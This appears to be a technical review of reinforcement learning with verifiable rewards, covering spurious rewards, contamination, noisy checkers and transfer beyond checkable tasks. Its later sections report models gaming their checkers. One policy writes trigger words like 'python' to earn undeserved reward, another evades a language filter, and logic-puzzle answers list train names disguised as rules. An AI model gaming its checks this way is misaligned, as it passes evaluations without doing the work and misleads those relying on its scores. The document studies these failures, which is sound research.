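Even if none of the gain comes from learning the format, a higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned from correct verdicts. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the usual reward with increasingly poor substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

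| Reward | An output earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss succeeds | 21.4 |
| Format only | it contains a box that isn't empty | 13.8 |

The random reward achieved almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But in tests on other model families, Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random, incorrect and format-only rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama 3.1 8B. It also found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a question, lowers the scores of the Qwen base models, so part of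 the gain may be recovery from an artificially low starting score.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with the poor rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. The researchers got much of the same effect without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4%.

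The format-only reward also seems to have worked through this habit. When the researchers gave the reward only to answers that didn't contain the word "python", it no longer improved the model. If the 13.8-point gain had come from learning to use the box, this restriction should not have removed it. The format-only result therefore shows what training can achieve without information about correctness, but it doesn't measure how many answers the matcher had previously missed.

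### Does clipping explain the gain?

Even if most of the answers rewarded at random are right, that probably doesn't explain why random rewards work. GRPO compares each rollout with its group, so most of the penalised answers would be right too, and the two effects should cancel.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, the limit on each update, upsets this balance. The limit is proportional to a word's current probability, so a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before clipping applies, while a word at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This could favour habits the model already has, such as writing Python. When the team removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in their revision of February 2026.

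Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got different results with the same model in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words, and they calculated that the part of the training signal it removed was at least 17 times smaller than the whole signal. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the calculation compares only sizes, and a small consistent push can add up over many updates while large random pushes cancel out.

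The runs without clipping are stronger evidence. Shao and colleagues had also seen some of their runs without clipping improve by chance. Clipping may make the gain more likely in some set-ups, but it can't be necessary.

### Had the models seen the test problems?

MATH-500 has been public for years, and Qwen's training data may have included it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model reconstructed 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from partial text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If a model has memorised answers, training might raise its score simply by making it recall them more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which examines the internals of Qwen models, reports that random and other uninformative rewards activate such memorised shortcuts.

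The results on newer problems fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems didn't exist when Qwen built the model, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Chen and colleagues argue against contamination as the cause because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved too. But this model had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the paper notes that both R1 and the original Llama show signs of having seen MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that had probably also seen the benchmark, improved more slowly. Chen and colleagues found no similar gain for this model, which would suggest that contamination alone isn't enough, but the two results conflict.

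Tests on newly generated problems are more informative. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and several versions of OLMo-2, an open model with published copies from different points in its pretraining. One version started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. The model can't have memorised those problems, so contamination isn't the whole explanation.

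The gains were very uneven. Four of that version's eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve versions from later in pretraining, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

### Does the starting model matter more than the reward?

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of the G rollouts in a group are right, they calculate that random rewards cost the right answers an average of

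n(G − n)/G

in advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when fourteen are right. But it is also 1.75 when only two are right, so the formula alone doesn't favour strong models. The paper adds that when most rollouts are right, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. This could explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why random rewards improve them at all.

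On a difficult set of past AIME problems, random rewards improved the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model and the Llama model trained on R1's outputs, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy drifted without improving much.

Mao and colleagues found that accuracy during training can't fully explain the gains, because the model being trained also matters. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, so both were rewarded for the same wrong answers. With rollouts from the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. With rollouts from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

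In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a line in a set form. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. The model had no arithmetic to practise in either case, so in the successful runs it probably learned to use the expected layout or to apply existing skills more reliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have become better at producing answers it could already work out. The 68.5% also comes from the best run alone, and identifying that run requires knowing the right answers.

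Most of the models in these experiments are old and small. Qwen2.5-Math and OLMo-2 date from 2024, and the largest model has 32 billion parameters. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the newer OLMo-3-7B, but random rewards had little effect on SmolLM2-1.7B. It is unclear how much of this applies to the leading models of 2026, which would have had far more training before any such experiment began.

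### Controls before crediting the checker

A fair comparison starts with the best score the base model can reach without training. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model given a few worked examples in its prompt. The choice of prompt can matter nearly as much as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Researchers should also report how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's outputs and how many outputs hit the token limit.

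The training run needs to be compared with two others that use the same data and number of steps, one with random rewards and one with format-only rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards, 7.7 more than with random rewards. The 7.7-point difference is the better estimate of what the checker's verdicts contributed. It is still rough, because a model trained on correct rewards might learn the same habits as one trained on random rewards, but learn them because they lead to correct answers. The result of a single random-reward run could also vary widely, so each condition needs several runs, and their average matters more than the best result.

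The test problems should be newer than the model or freshly generated. The experiment should include more than one model family, since a result that holds only for Qwen may reflect Qwen's pretraining. Researchers can also re-score the stored outputs with a second extractor that reads answers both inside and outside the box, as Lyu did on an ordinary processor without repeating any training.

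## What does a model learn from a checker that makes mistakes?

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Ordinary checkers are far more reliable, but answer matchers reject some right answers and test suites accept some wrong programs. The damage depends partly on how often these errors happen, but more on whether the policy can learn to produce the outputs the checker grades incorrectly.

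### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, and chance alone decides which. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong answer earns a. The difference is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss.

GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. If a share p of the answers is right, the mean reward is on average p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, which equals a + Jp. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives:

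Right answer: (1 − b) − (a + Jp) = J(1 − p)

Wrong answer: a − (a + Jp) = −Jp

With a perfect checker, these values would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J.

In the divisor task, a quarter of the rollouts gave the right answer, 24. With a perfect checker, the signal is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability a = 0.1 and rejects right ones with probability b = 0.3, then J = 1 − a − b = 0.6. The mean reward is still 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25, but the average signal shrinks to 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 for a right answer and 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 for a wrong one, which is J times its original size in both cases. In any one group, a right answer that the checker rejects can still get a negative advantage.

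GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the checker's errors can change. Here the mean reward happens to stay at 0.25, so the standard deviation stays at about 0.433. In a large group, the average advantage of a right answer falls from +1.73 to about +1.04. In most other cases the division adds a further factor, so scaling by J is exact only before the division, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

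### What the theory predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole training run. If w is the share of wrong answers to a task, their simplest model gives its rate of change as

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other factors are all positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and errors only make this slower. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, right answers disappear.

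The prediction depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the task, the notation or the wording. The policy must also sometimes answer correctly, since the update can't reinforce an answer that never occurs. The updates must be small, and training must continue long enough.

The equation also leaves out any penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy. With such a penalty, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so random errors lower the final result too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used this penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random errors lowered the result by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

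### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random before giving the reward. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Solved after training | Change (points) |
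|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning every time. Whether errors only slow training down is less clear, because the runs ended before the noisier ones could catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have contributed, since the training software gives a score of 0 to any answer that exceeds it.

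In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The division by the standard deviation explains this better than the theory of the last stage of training that Rad and colleagues connect it with. When few answers are right, a checker that makes only false negatives gives almost every answer 0. The standard deviation is then small, and dividing by it enlarges the signal from the rare passes. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite result, because without false negatives the last wrong answers should disappear faster.

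Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 problems from MBPP. The reward was the share of tests passed, and the team sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts. With correct results, the model scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems. Reversing 20% of groups, which makes J = 0.6, lowered the score by less than 1 point, though the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and performance fell substantially at 40% and above.

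The same study shows that J leaves something out even when errors are random. The first row of this table shows training without errors. In the other three settings, the flip rate was 10% and J was 0.8:

| What the team flipped together | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 |
| One test result for one rollout | 0.854 |

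Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, but doesn't mix right answers with wrong ones. The difference is clearest when all eight rollouts fail every test. If the checker reverses all eight results, every rollout gets a reward of 1 and the group has no effect, but if it reverses only one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65. The last two settings had only two runs each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

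The effect of checker errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

Rad's and Plesner's teams drew new errors each time the policy attempted a task, so a right answer that lost its reward once would usually get it later. But a wrong answer key rejects the right answer and accepts the same wrong answer every time.

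*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* measured the effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers used the model's own wrong answers to DeepScaleR problems as answer keys. They started with the set used for the incorrect rewards in *Spurious Rewards* and removed the answers that turned out to be right, which left 12,769 problems. The model trained on these keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

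The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were. With half the keys wrong, the researchers also tried five modified versions of the training algorithm, including some meant to correct for unreliable rewards. None did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO.

Training on the wrong keys also reduced the number of problems the model could solve in several attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. The trained model beat the untrained one on the first attempt but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both had more attempts. Training on correct keys improved results both on the first attempt and with more attempts.

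These findings are compatible with the theory of random errors because wrong keys break its main assumption. Suppose the key for the divisor task lists 18 instead of 24, and the policy gives only these two answers. The checker then accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one, so J = −1 for this task. If 90% of the other keys are right, the average J for the dataset may still be high, but more training will not make the policy answer 24 here. It will learn right answers on most tasks and wrong answers on those with wrong keys.

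The origin of the wrong keys matters because the policy can be rewarded only for answers it produces. It readily matched keys taken from its own mistakes, and its outputs became less varied. When the keys were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the policy matched them only occasionally, almost always with a wrong answer, and it ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.

J doesn't fully explain this result either. When every key is wrong, J can't be positive, yet the model trained on its own mistakes improved on the first attempt. It presumably learned the same habits that models learn from a format-only reward, and these helped on the test problems.

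The most direct evidence about human errors comes from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries. Researchers checked 600 of its training tasks by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Five base models were each 5 to 12 points less accurate after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

A policy may also learn to trigger a checker's errors through the wording or layout of its answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by deliberately adding errors to a perfect checker. Their task, from REASONING GYM, consists of decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer, so they could track the true reward throughout training.

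They trained two models for 500 steps, with a different planted error in each run. The table shows the percentage of new sums each model solved on the first attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo solved 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
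| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX layout | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Delay means the true reward rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. With random false negatives, however, OLMo was still well behind. The policies got around systematic false negatives by changing the layout of their answers. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified its output as English.

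In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stops improving. After about 50 steps, the checker with the 10% tolerance was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every rollout then earned a reward of 1, so the rewards within each group were uniform and the policy had nothing more to learn from them.

An instruction-tuned Qwen model was even more sensitive to tolerance. It collapsed at every setting except the tightest, 0.01%, where it only plateaued. The cascade of tests that Xin found accepting 10,001 for 10,000 also has a tolerance of 0.01%. But decimal sums give a policy many more chances to be slightly wrong than most competition problems do, so the cascade won't necessarily cause similar trouble on ordinary maths data.

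The two trigger words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. With "Certainly", Qwen put the word before mostly sound arithmetic. Given 16 attempts, it still solved 90.0% of the sums, almost the same as after normal training. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. It then solved only 4.0% in 16 attempts, compared with 86.2% before training.

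### Why the initial error rate was misleading

At the start, the "python" checker made few mistakes because the policy seldom wrote the word. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random made many more mistakes but did much less damage, because the policy could not make random errors more likely. It could make the "python" checker accept any answer by writing that one word.

Suppose one of eight rollouts is right and another is wrong but contains "python". Both get a reward of 1, so each has an advantage of +1.73, while the other six have −0.58. In later groups, every rollout with "python" is rewarded, while ordinary attempts succeed only about 20% of the time. The update therefore favours "python", and the checker's error rate rises as the policy writes it more often.

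Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended mainly on how often the trigger appeared before training and whether outputs containing it tended to be right. To measure the second, they averaged the advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker, and called this the conditional advantage. It is negative if those outputs do worse than the others in their groups.

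They then trained OLMo once for each of 51 three-word triggers. These are the four examples they describe in detail:

| Trigger | Share of initial outputs | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "reason step by" came from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but half as common, and it did no harm because the policy learned to answer correctly without it. Phrases that tended to accompany right answers spread along with the correct arithmetic and led to plateaus.

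A checker that makes fewer mistakes can even lead to worse training. When the researchers kept only half of the tolerance range, so that the checker accepted answers that were too high but not too low, or the reverse, it made fewer mistakes at first. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

Whether a model exploits a checker's error also depends on how often the error is rewarded. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only 50% of the time, the policies didn't exploit it, perhaps because ordinary arithmetic soon earned more reward than a trigger that worked half the time. At 80%, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. A model also has to produce the trigger before it can learn to exploit it. The instruction-tuned Qwen never wrote "python", so the error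 had no effect on it.

Using a perfect checker every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. The same outcomes appeared in OLMo3-32B, so they aren't limited to very small models. However, all of these errors were artificial and each trigger worked on every question, whereas real checkers often make mistakes specific to one task.

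### Training with MBPP's own tests

Zhang tested the effect of errors already in a real test suite. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct was trained on the same 250 MBPP tasks with either MBPP's own tests or the extra tests from MBPP+ as the reward. Zhang did five 400-step runs with each set, using matched random seeds, and fixed the main comparisons before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

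The models trained on MBPP's own tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on the extra tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 tasks they hadn't trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. The models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The upper bound Zhang compared with the limit of 1.5 points set in advance was 0.75.

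A gap of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain from training, which improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. The result rules out a large loss from the weaker tests, but not one that is moderate relative to that gain.

Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The confirmed share was 68.8% in the first version of the audit and fell as Zhang identified more of these cases.

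The false positives were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and flagged 77 training tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewards went to false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the checker's false positives. On average, false positives made up 14.5% of a task's rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made the typical mistakes on most of the worst-affected tasks. The rewards did provide a signal for exploiting false positives, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was one.

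The contrast with the "python" checker makes sense because no single habit gets wrong programs through all of MBPP's tests. A function that omits the century rule may pass weak leap-year tests, but that mistake wouldn't help with a list-sorting task. To exploit these tests more widely, a policy would have to learn a different mistake for each task or find a more general trick.

Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The upper bound on the gap stayed below 1.5 points for both, and the confirmed shares of wrong code were 45.4% and 62.8%. Zhang also found no growth in false positives in longer runs of 800 steps, with three seeds per model. The evidence is weaker for Llama because the test would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

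The average could hide lower scores on the weakly tested tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks flagged as leaky, training on MBPP's own tests lowered the first model's score by 1.60 points but raised deepseek-coder's by 1.39 points, so there is no consistent pattern.

Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to find a general trick, and a few hundred training steps may be too few for one to spread. MBPP's short functions also leave less room for tricks than a large software project does. Rajan's stronger attacker got patches with different behaviour past the tests on far more tasks than the weaker one, which suggests Zhang's result may not hold for more capable models.

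### Passing a logic checker without finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task in which one trick works on almost every problem. The model is given descriptions of trains, told which go east and which go west, and asked to write a logical rule that explains the difference. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car."

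The checker applies the model's rule to the trains and compares the results with the given directions. A model can therefore pass by writing "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which contains no rule. The checker judges each train correctly, but the specification requires only correct directions, while the task was meant to elicit a pattern that would apply to new trains.

Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains and cars. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses names that no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed after renaming. Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others looked like rules but referred to particular cars by name, for example that a train goes east if it contains car0_1 or one of several others.

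Shortcuts appeared in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which the researchers classify as models without RLVR. There were 458 shortcuts at the ten hardest of the twenty difficulty levels and 40 at the ten easiest. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison doesn't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts. It also doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models with a checker like this one. To test the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model with the Olmo 3 procedure. One copy got its reward from the original checker, and the other from a checker that renamed the objects first. According to Gupta and Joshi, the first copy's reward began to diverge from its true reward after about 250 steps. The gap stayed near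 zero for the second copy.

Helff and colleagues suggest that the disguised lists reflect pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler possible cause is that the prompt calls for a rule, and a list written as a rule looks more like one. Renaming can't catch every shortcut. A policy could describe each eastbound train by its full combination of colours and other features, which would still work after renaming without capturing any general pattern. The experiments cover only one kind of logic puzzle, so it is unclear how common such tricks are elsewhere.

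### Looking for exploitable errors before training

Developers can search for such tricks before training a model. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong outputs of known kinds and ran them through a loose checker and a stricter one. The loose maths checker accepted any output in which the first number was right, even if the final answer was wrong. A simple search guided only by the reward soon favoured such outputs. The average reward reached 0.97, but the stricter checker accepted only 15% of the outputs. Ray planted these faults and used a fixed set of answer templates, so the search was much easier than it would be with a real checker and a language model.

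Checking 16 samples per task, as Zhang did, takes little compute and can reveal errors that a particular policy is likely to trigger. The share of passing samples that failed the extra tests predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false positives in training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of those false positives. But a small sample misses rare mistakes, and programs produced during training exposed weak tests on another 74 tasks where the first check had found no problems.

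## Do gains extend beyond the tasks that can be checked?

Even a flawless test suite gives a model practice only at programming. The model's gains might not spread to other tasks a developer cares about, such as conversation, if no checker can grade those tasks, if the checker makes too many mistakes, or if the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) never produces a right answer for the checker to reward. The first problem requires a checker with a wider scope, the second a more accurate checker, and the third a better base model.

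### Transfer between checkable tasks

Stojanovski and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on one category of REASONING GYM puzzles, and tested them on other categories. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model improved little on the games themselves.

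Scores rose in 13 of the 16 reported pairs of training and test tasks. Two of the three losses were on ARC, a set of visual puzzles written out as text, where scores fell 2.3 points after training on algebra and 2.2 after training on games. The third was on games, where scores fell 0.8 points after training on logic. Transfer to tests from outside the library was also inconsistent. A Llama model of the same size trained on the library's maths tasks gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH, but these gains could be due to chance.

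Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a similar test with Qwen3.5-4B on maths, programming, general knowledge and SQL database queries. For each pair of domains, they calculated a lower bound that the model's true accuracy very probably exceeds. In nine of the 12 pairs, this bound was higher than the base model's measured accuracy.

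Maths was the best domain to train on. After maths training, the bound for general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. Maths was also the hardest domain to improve by training on other domains. After SQL training, the bound for maths was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. SQL improved little after training on the other domains, with every bound under 13%.

A lower bound below the base model's accuracy doesn't prove that the model got worse. With 4,096 problems, 64 responses to each and 95% confidence, the formula subtracts about 2.4 points from the measured accuracy, so SQL training probably lowered maths accuracy by only about 1.6 points. Some of the 25.9-point gain may come from learning the answer format, because the general-knowledge checker accepts only boxed answers and maths training teaches a model to box them.

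In both studies, transfer was usually positive and losses were small. But all of these tests have checkers, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to tasks without them.

### From maths to conversation

Conversation has no answer key, so developers usually train models for it with a learned reward model. A model trained this way differs from one trained on maths with a checker in both its tasks and its reward, so comparing the two can't separate the effects. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the tasks and the reward separately.

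Each training run used Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 prompts, which were competition maths problems, web questions on many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a checker with an answer key or from a reward model without one. For web questions, the checker was a small language model. The last two columns of the table show how well the trained models' responses did against those of GPT-4 models, with another language model choosing the winner.

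| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
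| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The maths scores hardly depended on the prompts or the reward. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics, yet chat training did almost as well on MATH-500 as maths training with a checker. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning. The base model may also have had most of the ability already, so that many kinds of training could bring it out, as random rewards did for some Qwen models. Training with the checker scored 2.6 points higher on AIME, but two runs of another setting differed by 1.5 points, so part of that advantage may be due to chance.

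Maths training with a checker raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a conversation benchmark, from 26.5 to 64.2, but part of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its responses within the length limit. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses hit that limit, compared with 3.2% afterwards.

Yin and colleagues' results with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct support this explanation. That model could already hold a conversation, and maths training with a checker raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on web questions with a checker lowered it to 25.0, while chat training with a reward model raised it to 45.9.

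More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, also built on Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained with the same model judge on 46 times as many web questions. It scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard, no better than the models trained on 5,000 prompts. The checkers compare final answers, so they don't reward the other qualities people look for in a conversation.

The programming gains may be partly due to format, which would make them weaker evidence of transfer from maths than they appear. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter version of the model scored 32.9% on HumanEval, far below the smaller version's 58.5%, and maths training raised it to 87.2%. The larger model is unlikely to have been that much worse at programming. On MATH-500, only 1.8% of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's answers had format errors, so format explains little of its gain on that test.

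Developers can train with a checker and a reward model one after the other. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on maths with a checker and then on chat with a reward model, it reached 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. In the opposite order, the maths stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. The chat scores depend on which model compares the responses. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, scores were much lower than with the original judge, but the chat-trained model still ranked clearly higher.

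### Maths answers that rules can't compare

Ordinary checkers also cannot verify some maths answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Their Principia collection has 248,748 training problems of this kind, and a separate benchmark has 2,158.

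Rule-based matchers often fail on such answers. In one of the researchers' examples, Math-Verify didn't match −4ni with −4in because the factors were in a different order and one i was in upright type. In another, it rejected a correct infinite product. The model had used m as the index instead of n, and the answer key began with the words "The generating function is".

To compare checkers, the researchers collected 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only OpenAI's o3 model accepted. Two people judged each answer and agreed on 168 of the 200. On those 168, o3 was right 94% of the time and Math-Verify 6%. The 6% doesn't measure Math-Verify's accuracy on ordinary answers, because the sample left out every answer on which the two checkers agreed.

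The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify accepted 88 wrong answers in this sample and rejected 70 right ones. Huang and colleagues had found that it almost never accepted a wrong answer when the answers were simpler.

Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three checkers. They used their own problems and DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

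| Training problems | Checker | Principia benchmark | AIME 2024 | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 11.3 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 24.1 | 23.0 | 28.7 |
| DeepScaleR | general-verifier, a small model judge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B, a large model judge | 27.4 | 24.2 | 30.5 |
| Principia | Math-Verify | 14.9 | 5.5 | 16.3 |
| Principia | general-verifier | 8.3 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
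| Principia | GPT-OSS-120B | 29.7 | 22.7 | 31.8 |

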